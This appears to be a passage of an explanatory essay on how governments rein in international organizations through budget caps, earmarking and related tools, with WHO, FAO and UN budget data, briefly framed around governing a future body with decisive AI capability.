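# How member states have reined in international organizations, and whether the same tools would work on a body with decisive AI capability

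## How member states lose and regain control of an international body

An international organization is a body that at least three states have set up by treaty, with a permanent staff and regular meetings. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses this definition, and its records of states' exits since 1914 cover 534 such bodies, from the United Nations to commissions that regulate traffic on a single river.

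Governments create international organizations to do work they could not do as well separately. Sometimes the staff then spend more than the governments meant to pay, or take positions and start projects the governments never intended. Governments have responded with a fairly small set of tools, from freezing the budget to withdrawing, and those tools have a long record. That record is also relevant to a kind of organization nobody has yet built, one with decisive AI capability, meaning AI strong enough that whoever controls it could prevail over the combined opposition of everyone else. Governments considering founding one would want to know beforehand which of the old tools they could still rely on.

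### How an international organization is built

Most international organizations have the same basic structure. An assembly of all the members meets every year or every few years to set the program of work and approve the budget. A smaller board or council supervises between assemblies. Both are called governing bodies. The permanent staff, or secretariat, does the daily work under an executive head, whose title may be director-general, secretary-general, president or managing director.

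At the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping safety, for example, an Assembly and a Council of governments decide by simple majority on regulations, the budget and whether to suspend members that do not pay (Hooghe and Marks, 2014, *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*). The staff of about 300 help the Council draft the budget, in a junior role, and otherwise support technical committees.

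Voting rules differ considerably between organizations. The World Health Organization's assembly gives each state one vote, while NATO's council requires unanimity. Votes at the World Bank depend on each state's shares, and Tierney (2008) calculated in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* that as few as eight of its 181 member states could therefore form a majority.

Most secretariats run on assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are dues that members owe under a fixed scale, and they make up the regular budget. Voluntary contributions are whatever members or others choose to give on top. Donors often earmark voluntary money, which means the secretariat must spend it on a purpose, place or project they have named. *Multi-bilateral aid for disease control* (2022) describes earmarked money as a growing share of the aid that passes through multilateral channels and as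 giving donors greater control. Lending institutions are funded differently. Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) subscribes capital, called its quota, which also determines most of its votes and its access to loans. The World Bank's arm for the poorest countries depends on replenishments, periodic rounds in which donors refill the fund.

### Principals and agents

Political scientists describe the relationship between governments and an international organization's staff using a framework borrowed from economics. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, treat delegation as a conditional grant of authority. A principal (here, the member states) empowers an agent (the organization and its staff) to act on its behalf, within limits of time or scope, and can take the authority back. Tierney calls a grant that nobody can revoke an abdication rather than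 delegation. If the founders of a body with decisive AI capability could not take back what they had given it, they would have abdicated in this sense, even if the treaty called it delegation.

Governments hand over authority partly because a treaty cannot foresee every contingency and somebody has to fill the gaps. Hooghe and Marks add that independent staff can gather information that governments might not share with one another, make promises more credible, and set an agenda so that negotiators do not cycle endlessly through rival proposals. Tierney details an unusually clear case from the end of the Persian Gulf War in 1991. The United States would not agree to a permanent ceasefire unless someone verified that Iraq was giving up its weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq would not allow American troops on its soil. Both would accept UN inspectors, so the Security Council created a Special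 Commission, UNSCOM, with a staff of 100 to 120.

Member states that delegate to an international body risk agency slack, which Hawkins and colleagues define as independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. Staff may shirk by putting in too little effort, or they may shift policy toward their own preferences, which Hawkins and colleagues call slippage. Slack differs from autonomy, the room for maneuver that remains once the principal has its controls in place, because staff can also use autonomy to benefit the members. Even when the agent is loyal, members spend money and attention on writing its mandate and monitoring it. Hawkins and colleagues count that spending, together with the damage from slack, as agency losses.

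Staff get some of their discretion directly from the mandate. The Security Council, for example, let UNSCOM pick inspection sites that no government had named. Expertise also gives staff discretion. Governments regularly ask international officials to help design new organizations, and *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that the officials gain discretion even when they openly oppose what the states prefer. Conflicting instructions are another source. Gutner (2005), in *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, traces part of the World Bank's uneven environmental performance to "antinomic delegation", in which states give an organization tasks that conflict with each other. A gap between mandate and results is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that staff have departed from their instructions.

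*Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney 2003) lists staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts as ways to rein in an errant organization. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt et al. 2022) observes that oversight has grown along with the powers of international bureaucracies. But in most organizations the principal is collective, a group of states that must agree among themselves before it can instruct or punish the secretariat. A single member can quit the group, Tierney points out, but it cannot fire the agent or give it binding orders. The European Commission is different because it answers to both the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and either can act against it without the other.

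UNSCOM shows how much protection this gives. New instructions needed nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. UNSCOM set up its own intelligence-analysis unit despite American objections and, in 1995, a unit to uncover hidden weapons work despite Russian objections. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspectors were too aggressive, they carried on, because the Council as a whole had not told them to stop. French and Russian diplomats saw this as defiance, but Tierney sees it as staff carrying out their 1991 mandate. He has a good case, because the inspections had apparently worked. After the 2003 invasion, a far larger American search with free access to all of Iraq found no such weapons.

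### A vote that one payer cannot win

A hypothetical organization has eleven members with one vote each and a budget of $100 million a year. One member contributes $30 million and the other ten contribute $7 million each. The secretariat runs a program that costs $20 million, of which the largest contributor pays $6 million and each of the others pays $1.4 million. The program is worth nothing to the largest contributor but $3 million to each of the others, so each of them gains a net $1.6 million.

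The large payer moves to abolish the program and loses by ten votes to one. It needs five more votes for a majority of six. Each of those members would want at least $1.6 million a year in favors to make up for losing the program, or $8 million in all, and the large payer would save only $6 million. So the program continues. The same ten members would vote against a motion to reprimand the staff or replace the director over it, and the secretariat knows this.

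If votes are proportional to contributions, the result reverses. The large payer holds 30 percent of the votes and needs only three partners with 7 percent each to reach 51 percent. Their support costs $4.8 million, less than the $6 million at stake.

If each member again has one vote, but the $20 million pays for something no member values, such as a second headquarters, all eleven gain from stopping it, and the motion passes unanimously once somebody notices the waste. It may go unnoticed, though, because a small member would save only $1.4 million and so will not pay for a $2 million audit by itself, even though the audit would save the group ten times its cost.

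In the first case, where ten members like the program, the large payer can still withdraw its $30 million without anyone's consent. Each of the others would then have to pay $10 million instead of $7 million to keep the budget whole, which would hurt them more than losing the program. Whether they believe it would withdraw depends on its outside option, which is what it could obtain without the organization.

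In practice, a shift in voting power does not always change what an organization does. *Principles or Principals?* (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney 2011) examines the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. During its pilot phase, from 1991 to 1994, the donor states were its principals, and it gave out more than $700 million. The members then moved authority over policies and projects to a council in which developing countries had more influence. Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney expected money to shift toward the local projects that recipients preferred, such as water and sewage, and away from the World Bank, which donors preferred as manager. Their early results showed neither shift, at least not promptly. More agencies did begin running projects, but only about a decade later.

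One explanation they consider is that powerful states get their way outside the formal rules. Staff may also adjust before a vote is needed. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith model a secretariat that biases its recommendations, and find that all members are willing to take part only if the secretariat is not too competent. Voting rules show who can formally punish the staff more reliably than they show whom the staff listen to.

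### Two meanings of drift

Drift is movement of an organization's work, spending or positions away from what a given member or group of members wants, so a claim of drift has to specify whose wishes it is measured against. In the invented organization, the unwanted headquarters is drift by the staff against every member. With the popular program, the staff are doing what a majority wants, so it is drift only from the large payer's point of view. The United States was in much the same position at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in the early 1980s.

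Hooghe and Marks link each problem to a different choice that states make. When states delegate to independent staff, they risk the staff pursuing their own agenda. When states pool authority by agreeing to majority votes, they risk losing votes they care about. Tierney borrows an example from the political scientist David Lake, a liberal Democrat who lives in a heavily Republican district. Lake dislikes how his congressman votes, but he can't accuse him of shirking for following the majority of the district.

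The risk of rogue staff and the risk of hostile majorities are largely separate. Across 72 organizations in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found practically no correlation (r = 0.02) between delegation, which gives power to staff, and pooling, which gives power to majorities of members. The International Maritime Organization has a great deal of pooling but a weak secretariat. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a strong secretariat that can even take member states to court, but its members have kept their vetoes. A government should therefore look at different parts of the treaty depending on which risk worries it.

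The distinction also determines what counts as success. If the staff have been acting against all the members, a tool that brings them back serves everyone, and its success can fairly be judged against the shared mandate. If a majority has been outvoting a large contributor, a tool that moves the organization toward the contributor takes control away from the majority, and staff who give in are departing from their own principal's instructions. Either outcome can be described as reform. Many withdrawals seem to be of the second kind. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) note that the state that leaves has often moved away from the other members, who may be content. Many cases are also mixed, because staff with projects of their own have good reason to choose ones that a blocking group will protect.

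### Exit, voice and the six tools

Dissatisfied customers or members can leave or stay and press for change. The usual names for these options, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. But where leaving is easy, the people most able to complain may go first, and those who remain put up with bad service.

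States mostly try to change an international organization from within before leaving it. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, they first use votes, funding, leadership and diplomacy, and withdrawal is often a last-ditch attempt to get a change that those have failed to bring. Six tools, listed here in rough order of severity, cover most of what states do.

| Tool | What members do | Who can use it |
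|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | Allow increases for inflation only (zero real growth), or freeze the sum in money terms so that inflation shrinks it (zero nominal growth) | The governing body, often at the urging of large payers |
| Earmarking | Give money only for a purpose, place or project they name | Any donor alone |
| Shareholder votes | Use weighted votes, or consent to new capital, to steer loans and policy | Large shareholders, usually with partners |
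| Removing the head | Dismiss the executive head or refuse a further term | The governing body |
| Withholding dues | Pay assessed contributions late, in part or not at all | Any member alone, in breach of what it owes |
| Withdrawal | Leave, usually after a notice period | Any member alone, where the treaty allows it |

The order is only approximate, since a twenty-year freeze can take more from a secretariat than one member's late payment. A member can earmark funds, withhold them or withdraw from the body without anyone else's vote, so these are the natural tools for a payer that keeps losing votes.

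### Three tests

Member states have regained control only if the organization acts differently, as shown by where it spends money, whom it hires, or which loans or programs it approves. A new committee or a promise of reform is not enough. At the Global Environment Facility, members rewrote the voting rules, but the pattern of grants stayed much the same. The change also has to be one that a named member or group wanted.

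When an organization changes course after pressure from a member state, the pressure may not be the cause. A secretariat may cut its spending after a large member stops paying, but a new director may have arrived in the same year, or the other members may have wanted the cuts anyway. Timing, records of what staff and delegates said privately, and comparison with similar bodies that came under no pressure can help identify the cause. Observers can also underestimate a member's control. If staff slant their advice to keep a powerful member content, as in the model by Malis and colleagues, that member never needs to punish anyone, so a record without sanctions could mean very strong control or none.

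An attempt to regain control can be judged by whether its effects lasted and what harm it did. The effects may not last, because staff can wait out a hostile government, and an assembly can restore next year what it cut this year. The harm includes agency losses, the useful work that stopped along with the unwanted work, and the damage to members who had no part in the quarrel. The state using the tool also gives something up. For example, a state that leaves to force a reform has no vote on that reform while it is outside.

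## Capping the budget at zero growth

A cap on the regular budget is the mildest of the six tools, and the United States has pressed for one across the UN system since 1981. The cap may be zero real growth, which lets the budget rise with inflation, or zero nominal growth, which does not.

### Baseline, adjustment and vote

*Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999) explains how the World Health Organization calculates a zero-real-growth budget. The baseline was the $842,654,000 that the assembly approved in May 1997 for 1998 and 1999. In January 1999 the executive board discussed the 2000–2001 budget at that same figure. In April, before the assembly's vote, the secretariat would add the inflation it expected at headquarters and in the six regions. It would also adjust for movements of the dollar against the Swiss franc and five regional currencies, which could raise or lower the total. The adjusted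 sum would then become the baseline for 2002–2003.

Suppose the secretariat expected higher prices to raise its costs by 4 percent and a stronger dollar to lower them by 1 percent. The budget would rise to about $868 million under zero real growth but stay at $842.7 million under zero nominal growth.

Members can quietly cut the budget by accepting a lower estimate of inflation than the secretariat's. The budget then shrinks in real terms while everybody still calls it zero real growth, and the next budget starts from the smaller sum. For 1988–1989, WHO's members approved $21.95 million, or 4 percent, less than the secretariat thought it needed to keep its purchasing power.

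Agencies handle inflation differently. *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system* (Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum, 2024) collects the agencies' own descriptions for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses an inflation forecast for the euro area, absorbs any error during the budget period and corrects for it later. Its 2024–2025 budget, for example, made up for misjudged inflation in 2020–2021. The International Labour Organization (ILO) forecasts prices separately for each type of cost and each location. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) usually works under a ceiling of zero nominal growth. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) pay dues in multiples of a fixed unit, which has been 318,000 Swiss francs since 2006.

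### What a cap does over ten years

If a budget is frozen in nominal terms while prices rise 3 percent a year, after ten years it buys about 74 percent of what it bought at the start (1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

The effect on staffing is harsher than that number suggests. If pay takes 75 of the 100 and keeps up with 3 percent inflation, the same staff will cost 75 × 1.03¹⁰ after ten years, or 101, more than the whole budget. Long before then, the secretariat has to cut posts or find someone else to pay for them. At ICAO, staff account for about 80 percent of the regular budget, so at the same inflation rate an unchanged staff would use up a frozen budget in less than eight years.

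Zero real growth is gentler, but it can still leave less money for programs if pay rises faster than prices. Suppose pay again takes 75 of the 100 and rises 1 percent a year above inflation. After ten years it takes 75 × 1.01¹⁰, or about 83, leaving about 17 for programs instead of 25. Programs have lost almost a third of their money, although nobody voted for a cut. To keep 25 for programs, the agency would have to cut 9 to 10 percent of its posts.

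How much a freeze cuts a budget in real terms also depends on inflation in the budget's currency. Consumer prices in Geneva rose 10.1 percent between January 2006 and March 2024, so ITU's frozen unit lost about 9 percent of its value in eighteen years. At 3 percent annual inflation, it would have lost that much in a little over three years. If ITU had indexed the unit to Geneva prices, the unit would be 350,100 francs and members would be paying about 13 million francs more each year.

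### The Geneva Group

In the eleven-member example earlier, a large payer with one vote could not stop a program that the others liked. As former colonies joined the UN in the early 1960s, its largest payers faced the same problem. In 1964 the United States and Britain set up the Geneva Group, an informal club for states that pay more than 1 percent of the UN's regular budget. The State Department inspector general's *Review of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs’ Efforts* (2026) counts 17 members, which together pay about 61 percent of UN organizations' assessed budgets. They would cast about 9 percent of the votes in an assembly of 193 states.

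The group works mainly by sharing information. Its members' diplomats meet in the cities where the agencies are based, including Geneva, Rome, Paris and Vienna. They often get briefings on budget documents before the formal release, and they share what they learn so that their governments raise the same points in each governing body. Senior officials from the capitals meet twice a year to discuss the agencies as a whole.

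Large contributors have not always wanted to act jointly. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1970) told US diplomats that four powers did not need to approach the UN secretary-general jointly about budget growth. Washington preferred that each delegation make a similar case separately. The Geneva Group also objected when the United States, partly to encourage restraint, began paying its dues late in the year. *Delaying U.S. Payments To International Organizations May Not Be The Best Means* (1983), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says members complained that late payment could raise costs for those who paid on time and that it treated well-run and badly run agencies alike.

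Agreement on a cap was easier. From 1981, US policy called for zero net program growth and for agencies to absorb a significant part of their unavoidable cost increases. GAO's *U.S. Participation in U.N. Program Budgets* (1984) credits this campaign with contributing to lower program growth in most UN agencies' 1984–85 budgets. According to GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets* (2003), the United States urged the same rule on UNESCO. *Jointly financed activities*, a record kept by the UN system's coordinating board (CEB), shows that by 1987 the agencies' own finance officers had adopted the rule for bodies whose costs the agencies shared. Those bodies' budgets had grown more than twice as fast as the agencies' regular budgets since 1975.

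A minority of states could hold budgets at zero growth because UN bodies mostly settle budgets by consensus, and a majority that could outvote the main funders usually prefers a deal. According to State Department OIG, an American delegate who cannot get consensus for zero nominal growth can stay out of the consensus, force a vote and perhaps lose it, or settle for a smaller increase than proposed. In 2023 the United States settled for 1.7 percent instead of a proposed 5 percent at the Universal Postal Union, and for 2.4 percent instead of 6.9 percent at the World Meteorological Organization.

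### WHO and FAO under caps

WHO's regular budget rose 29 percent in dollars over the decade before 1999, but the number of posts it funded in established offices fell 9 percent, from 2,889 to 2,617. Headquarters posts fell the most, by 23 percent. WHO put the loss of purchasing power over twelve years at 21 percent.

The 21 percent figure is probably somewhat high. WHO calculated it by adding up six successive shortfalls, each measured against the secretariat's own projections of its needs. By a simpler measure WHO also gave, the cost of employing mid-level and senior professionals rose 31 percent over ten years, barely more than the budget. The dollar's 11 percent fall against the Swiss franc added to the strain at headquarters. The lost posts are firmer evidence of a shortfall. Professional salaries had risen only in line with prices, so generous pay did not cause the losses. Members had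 not fully compensated WHO for rising costs, so its cap was tighter than zero real growth.

In 2001 the director-general of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wanted $685 million for 2002–2003, before cost increases. Some members asked what would happen if the figure stayed at $650 million. FAO's *Summary Programme of Work and Budget 2002-2003* (2001) forecasts the effects in unusual detail, line by line, for a program of work that also draws on some income besides dues.

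| Budget chapter | With growth ($ million) | Reduction under the cap ($ million) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and direction | 55.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Technical and economic programs | 314.9 | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Cooperation and partnerships | 184.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Technical Cooperation Programme | 101.7 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Support services | 66.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Common services | 45.7 | 0 | 0 |
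| Total, with contingencies | 769.8 | 35.1 | 4.6 |

Two chapters, the technical programs and the Technical Cooperation Programme, would bear over two-thirds of the reduction. The technical programs would not get nineteen new posts meant to fill gaps in fields such as statistics and aquaculture. Funding for a project to improve the quality of agricultural data would drop from $916,000 to $38,000. The budgets of the director-general's office, the legal office and the governing bodies would not be cut.

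These were reductions from a proposed increase. FAO had asked each unit what it would do with extra money, and it produced the capped version by removing those proposals. Nobody had to show that an existing activity was worth more than the new one it kept out. FAO's management also wanted the larger budget, so it had good reason to present losses that members would mind. The document is therefore better evidence of how a secretariat responds to a cap than of how much harm a cap must do.

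### The budgets for 2026–27

FAO still works under a cap. For 2026–27 it proposed the same budget as for the previous two years, $1,021.7 million, although it expected costs to rise by $50.8 million. In July 2025 its conference agreed by consensus on a lower figure, $1,007.9 million, and, according to FAO, asked management to find $13.8 million in savings beyond the $26.4 million already in the proposal. The new total is only 55 percent above the $650 million of 2000–2001, an average rise of about 1.7 percent a year before adjusting for exchange rates.

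Exchange rates can change how much a budget freeze lets an organization spend. FAO's *Medium Term Plan 2026-29 and Programme of Work and Budget 2026-27* (2025) splits the proposed budget into $590.5 million and 406.8 million euros. Together these come to $1,046.1 million at the 2024–25 rate of $1.12 to the euro, but $1,021.7 million at the 2026–27 rate of $1.06. The new rate therefore made room for $24.4 million of spending under an unchanged dollar total. That covered nearly half of the expected cost increases, and the $26.4 million in savings covered about the rest. But the dollar was actually weakening. FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, said it had lost more than 10 percent against the euro in two years. FAO protects itself against exchange-rate changes by collecting dues in both currencies.

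WHO has moved partly in the other direction. In 2025 its director-general asked members to pay 20 percent more in dues, partly to make up for lost American money, though he also proposed cutting the core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and the number of departments by more than half. The UN adopted a $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026 during a cost-cutting drive.

The State Department OIG found that 68.2 percent of the UN organizations to which the United States pays dues had no budget increase in 2021. The share fell to 45.7 percent in 2024, probably because inflation had made a nominal freeze hard to defend, and recovered to 61.9 percent in 2025. Zero nominal growth is still common, but fewer organizations are held to it when prices rise fast, which is when it would reduce their purchasing power most.

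### Does a cap discipline a secretariat?

Supporters of caps argue that a fixed total forces an organization to set priorities. If money for a new project has to come from an old one, somebody must ask whether the old one is still worth funding. According to CEB, the agencies' finance officers concluded in 1991 that under zero real growth, they could make room for new priorities only by adjusting existing work. WHO's experience partly supports this argument, since the deepest staff cuts fell on headquarters.

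But a cap fixes only the total, and somebody still has to choose the cuts. If members leave the choice to the secretariat, it can protect its favorite projects and give up work that members value. In 1981 GAO, the US audit agency, urged the State Department to work with other large contributors to identify marginal activities, so that they would have a common strategy for reducing growth. Three years later GAO found that budget documents did not clearly show who would use an agency's work or what results to expect, and that American officials sometimes got them too late. Without that information, delegates can debate little beyond the overall rate of growth.

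*Review of Budgeting in Organizations of the United Nations System* (Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum, 2024) found that some agencies, including WHO, still give their governing bodies only minimal financial detail, and recommended that governing bodies ask agency heads not to reduce it further. Early caps did not make the agencies efficient either. In 1997, after some fifteen years of American pressure for zero growth, the State Department still accepted that the five organizations GAO had studied were less efficient and effective than they should be. They might have been worse without the caps, but this record suggests that caps are not enough on their own.

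Critics say that caps weaken the core work that only dues reliably fund. Common Dreams (2012) reports one such complaint, that the UN's regular budget had grown almost fourteenfold since 1971, when it was $157 million, but only threefold after inflation, too little for all the tasks and members added since. That is still a large real increase, so the complaint holds only if the tasks grew even faster. FAO's management has tried to shield food standards, plant protection and statistics in the 2026–27 budget, but FAO warns that it may not be able to keep doing so if the regular budget stays flat.

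Members can reduce this danger by deciding what to protect as well as how much to spend. FAO's members have told it to give the Technical Cooperation Programme at least 17 percent of the regular budget from 2028–29. Under the capped budget of 2001, the program would have received 14 percent and taken the largest proportional cut. A floor like this protects the members' priorities, which a cap alone cannot do, but it leaves less for everything else.

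A cap on dues also does not stop an organization's total revenue from growing. Chernikov and colleagues report that between 2011 and 2023, assessed contributions to the UN system rose only slightly, while voluntary contributions went from $23.9 billion to $46.8 billion and total revenue from $39.6 billion to $67.6 billion. Caps may not have caused the shift, since many donors like to choose what they pay for, but an agency that cannot get more from its assembly has a strong reason to look for donors. At FAO, voluntary money is expected to cover $3.3 billion of a $4.3 billion program in 2026–27. Voluntary money is also less dependable than dues. FAO raised $2.1 billion in 2022 but $1.8 billion in 2024, and the UN system's total income fell by 1.9 percent in real terms in 2024, according to *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan 2026). A government that supported a cap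 to restrain an agency may therefore end up with a larger agency whose work depends more on what individual donors will pay for.

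## Earmarking contributions

Voluntary contributions to UN agencies have outgrown dues, and most of them come with conditions. In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, Graham (2024) reports that donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN's $60 billion budget in 2021. The common worry is that earmarking shifts power from the governing body to individual donors.

### How an earmarked grant works

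The donor and the secretariat sign an agreement that states what the grant is for, and the secretariat keeps separate accounts for it. The donor can also ask for regular reports, extra evaluations or particular ways of working. An earmark lets a minister tell parliament what the country's contribution achieved, whereas core money goes into a common pool where nobody can trace one government's share.

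The secretariat usually adds a charge for overhead, such as accounting and legal work. Suppose a donor gives $11 million, of which $10 million goes to the project and $1 million to overhead. If supporting the project costs headquarters $1.5 million, the missing $500,000 has to come from dues or other flexible money. The donor has then directed $500,000 of the members' common funds as well as its own $11 million. Chernikov and colleagues found that agencies charge different rates, although four of them, including UNICEF, have agreed on a common approach. The EU supports letting WHO recover its full costs, according to *WHA79*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS).

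Overhead income also makes an agency's core staff depend on its projects, because the agency loses that income when donors cancel them. At WHO, overhead income came to $662 million for 2024–2025, or 14 percent of the money for the base budget, which excludes polio and emergency appeals. One agency reported that it had laid off more than 30 percent of its staff because it had lost both project money and the overhead that supported core work. It was responding to a survey for *Mapping of Multilateral Organisations' Response to the Current Funding Environment*, by MOPAN, a network that assesses multilateral organizations.

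WHO sorts voluntary contributions into three types, and the conditions on some are much tighter than on others. Core contributions have no conditions. Thematic funds give the secretariat some choice within a broad area, such as immunization. Specified contributions must be spent on a narrow purpose by a deadline. For example, a donor might give money for measles vaccination in one country, to be spent by the end of next year. In 2022–2023, specified money made up 87 percent of voluntary contributions, thematic money 6 percent and core money 6.6 percent. The specified share has since reached 91 percent, according to *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

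### From exception to norm

The UN's early technical assistance programs accepted voluntary contributions but did not let donors earmark them. Graham traces the end of this ban to the 1960s, when states such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes and the UN changed its rules to accept it. These governments wanted to add to the UN's work and did not plan to take decisions away from its governing bodies. Decades later, other donors used the same rules to replace unearmarked contributions with earmarked ones and limit what the UN could do.

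Earmarking began to rise steeply in the 1990s. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, put the earmarked share of these organizations' resources at almost nothing in 1990 and about half in 2020. They attribute the rise to donors' priorities diverging after the Cold War, parliaments and auditors wanting results they could trace, and agencies short of money seeking more of it. Core funding stayed largely stable, so earmarks mostly added to it. On these figures, governing bodies still controlled roughly the same sums as before, but did not control most of the growth.

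In 2021, donors earmarked nearly 80 percent of contributions to the UN development system, the agencies and funds that deliver aid. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra 2026), by a former UN assistant secretary-general, cites a more recent study which found that only 12 percent of the system's funding was core voluntary money overseen by its boards.

At the World Bank, earmarked money passes through trust funds, which the Bank manages for donors separately from its own capital. According to Heinzel and colleagues, trust funds contribute to about 80 percent of specific investment loans, the Bank's more traditional kind. The figure is about 40 percent for loans that pay out on results and 35 percent for loans that support policy reforms. These percentages count every loan with any trust-fund money, so the earmarked share of the Bank's lending could be far smaller.

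### Which WHO programs fill up

WHO's assembly approves a budget that is partly a fundraising target. For 2024–2025 the base budget was $4,968 million. By the end of March 2025, the secretariat had or expected 96 percent of that amount, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). But the money was very unevenly spread.

The table covers six of WHO's ten technical goals, but the shares of budget and flexible money are out of the total for all ten. Flexible money means dues, overhead income and core voluntary contributions. The last column comes from WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results.

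| Goal | Budget ($ million) | Received or expected (% of budget) | Share of technical budget (%) | Share of flexible money (%) | Output targets met by end of 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to essential health services | 1,534.7 | 111 | 39 | 38 | 47 |
| Less financial hardship from health costs | 112.7 | 44 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Access to medicines and vaccines | 319.0 | 113 | 8 | 6 | 54 |
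| Preparing countries for emergencies | 404.5 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 86 |
| Preventing epidemics | 323.8 | 76 | 8 | 4 | 45 |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies | 485.7 | 58 | 12 | 14 | 38 |

The best-funded goals include most of the programs against particular diseases, which attract tightly earmarked grants. Five years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, preparing for emergencies had only half of the $404.5 million the assembly had voted for it. The governments in that assembly, and the other donors, chose to fund other things. Funding for the same goal also varied by location. Headquarters had 172 percent of its budget for access to health services, while the office for the Americas had 67 percent.

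In principle, a secretariat can offset an earmark. Say it spends $15 million of dues on vaccines and $15 million on disease surveillance, and a donor adds $10 million for vaccines. The secretariat can shift $10 million of dues from vaccines to surveillance. Vaccines still get $15 million and surveillance now gets $25 million, although the accounts correctly show that all the donor's money went to vaccines. A $40 million grant would be too big to offset, because even if the secretariat spent all its dues on surveillance, vaccines would get $40 million and surveillance $30 million.

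Most of WHO's flexible money followed the budget, though the secretariat used some of it to fill gaps. Flexible money made up 42 percent of WHO's base funding, which seems enough to offset a good deal of earmarking. Yet access to health services received 38 percent of the flexible money for technical work, almost exactly its share of the budget, although it already had more than it needed overall. One likely reason is that flexible money mostly pays for staff. By March 2025 WHO had spent $1,038 million of it on its workforce, and it cannot quickly retrain a malaria specialist as an expert on health insurance.

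Earmarks can also leave an organization short of money for salaries even when its budget is almost fully funded. WHO had funding for 96 percent of its base budget but still forecast a $317 million shortfall in pay for existing staff through 2025. Half of that shortfall was at headquarters, which had funding equal to 122 percent of its base budget. WHO attributed the mismatch mainly to money it could spend only on specified purposes.

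The effect on results is harder to see. WHO describes its results as highly sensitive to financing, but its work on preparing for emergencies met 86 percent of its output targets on half its budget, while its work on access to health services met 47 percent with more than enough money. Some targets are easier than others, and the work on detecting and responding to emergencies, which was also short of money, met the fewest. These figures are good evidence that the assembly could not get its own priorities funded, but they are little help in judging how much health work suffered.

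### How much control donors gain

An earmark works better for starting a program than for stopping one. In the earlier eleven-member example, the largest contributor could not have used an earmarked grant to end the program it disliked, because dues paid for that program. It could only have funded one it preferred alongside it. If it had also been giving unearmarked voluntary money, it could have attached conditions to that money and left the majority with less to spend.

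Governing bodies lose influence when donors earmark contributions. Graham's history of UN funding rules shows that these bodies have no direct control over this money, so a developing country with an equal vote may have little say over most of what an agency does. *Follow the Money* (2017), an earlier article by Graham, adds that new rules also let private donors contribute. The Gates Foundation became WHO's second-largest donor, which gave it more influence over spending than most member states, although it has no vote.

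The evidence that donors gain is more mixed. Clinton and Sridhar's *Who pays for cooperation in global health?* compared the finances of WHO, the World Bank and two global health funds, and concluded that donors could now control and monitor aid more closely at every stage. But in *Resourcing International Organizations*, Goetz and Patz call the effects on the power of organizations and their funders "far from clear-cut". Their 2017 article introduces eleven studies of how international organizations raise money, and draws on their own data on budget procedures at the UN and twelve of its specialized agencies from 2006 to 2015. The formal procedures hardly changed in that period. Members and staff could not agree on new ones, so they added trust funds and donor meetings alongside the old ones.

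Several of the studies that Goetz and Patz summarize suggest growing donor influence. Reinsberg found that donors set up trust funds inside multilateral organizations to influence the organizations' priorities and even their staffing. Graham observed that each fund with several donors has its own small group of governors, so one agency may answer to many different groups. Ege and Bauer compared 15 organizations and found that those more dependent on voluntary contributions employed a smaller share of their staff on permanent contracts. Staff whose next contract depends on a new grant have a strong reason to please the donor, though the study did not test whether they do.

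Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg studied the drawbacks of this control. They collected evaluations of 7,571 projects that five development organizations ran between 1990 and 2020, and compared projects that had some earmarked money with those that had none, adjusting for country, sector and year. At the World Bank, evaluators rated the Bank's own work 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects, on a scale from 1 to 6. The Bank also spent about 1.5 times as much each year supervising them.

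Donors might earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. Donors also prefer some types of World Bank loan to others, so the researchers used how common earmarks were among loans of a project's type that year to predict whether the project had earmarked money. They also adjusted for how well the other projects of that type performed. Earmarked projects still did worse and cost more to supervise.

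The loss in quality is small and does not appear in ratings of whether projects achieved their aims. Among the five organizations, the loss was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The difference in supervision costs is much larger. Donors that earmark money are paying for extra monitoring, which is an agency loss as defined earlier. The study did not measure whether they got more of what they wanted.

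### Playing donors off against each other

A secretariat with many donors may have more freedom than one with a single donor. If one government demands too much, staff can take the project to another. Staff also write many of the proposals, so a donor may be choosing from a list that the secretariat drew up. Goetz and Patz stress that secretariats often shape their own funding rather than merely adjust to it.

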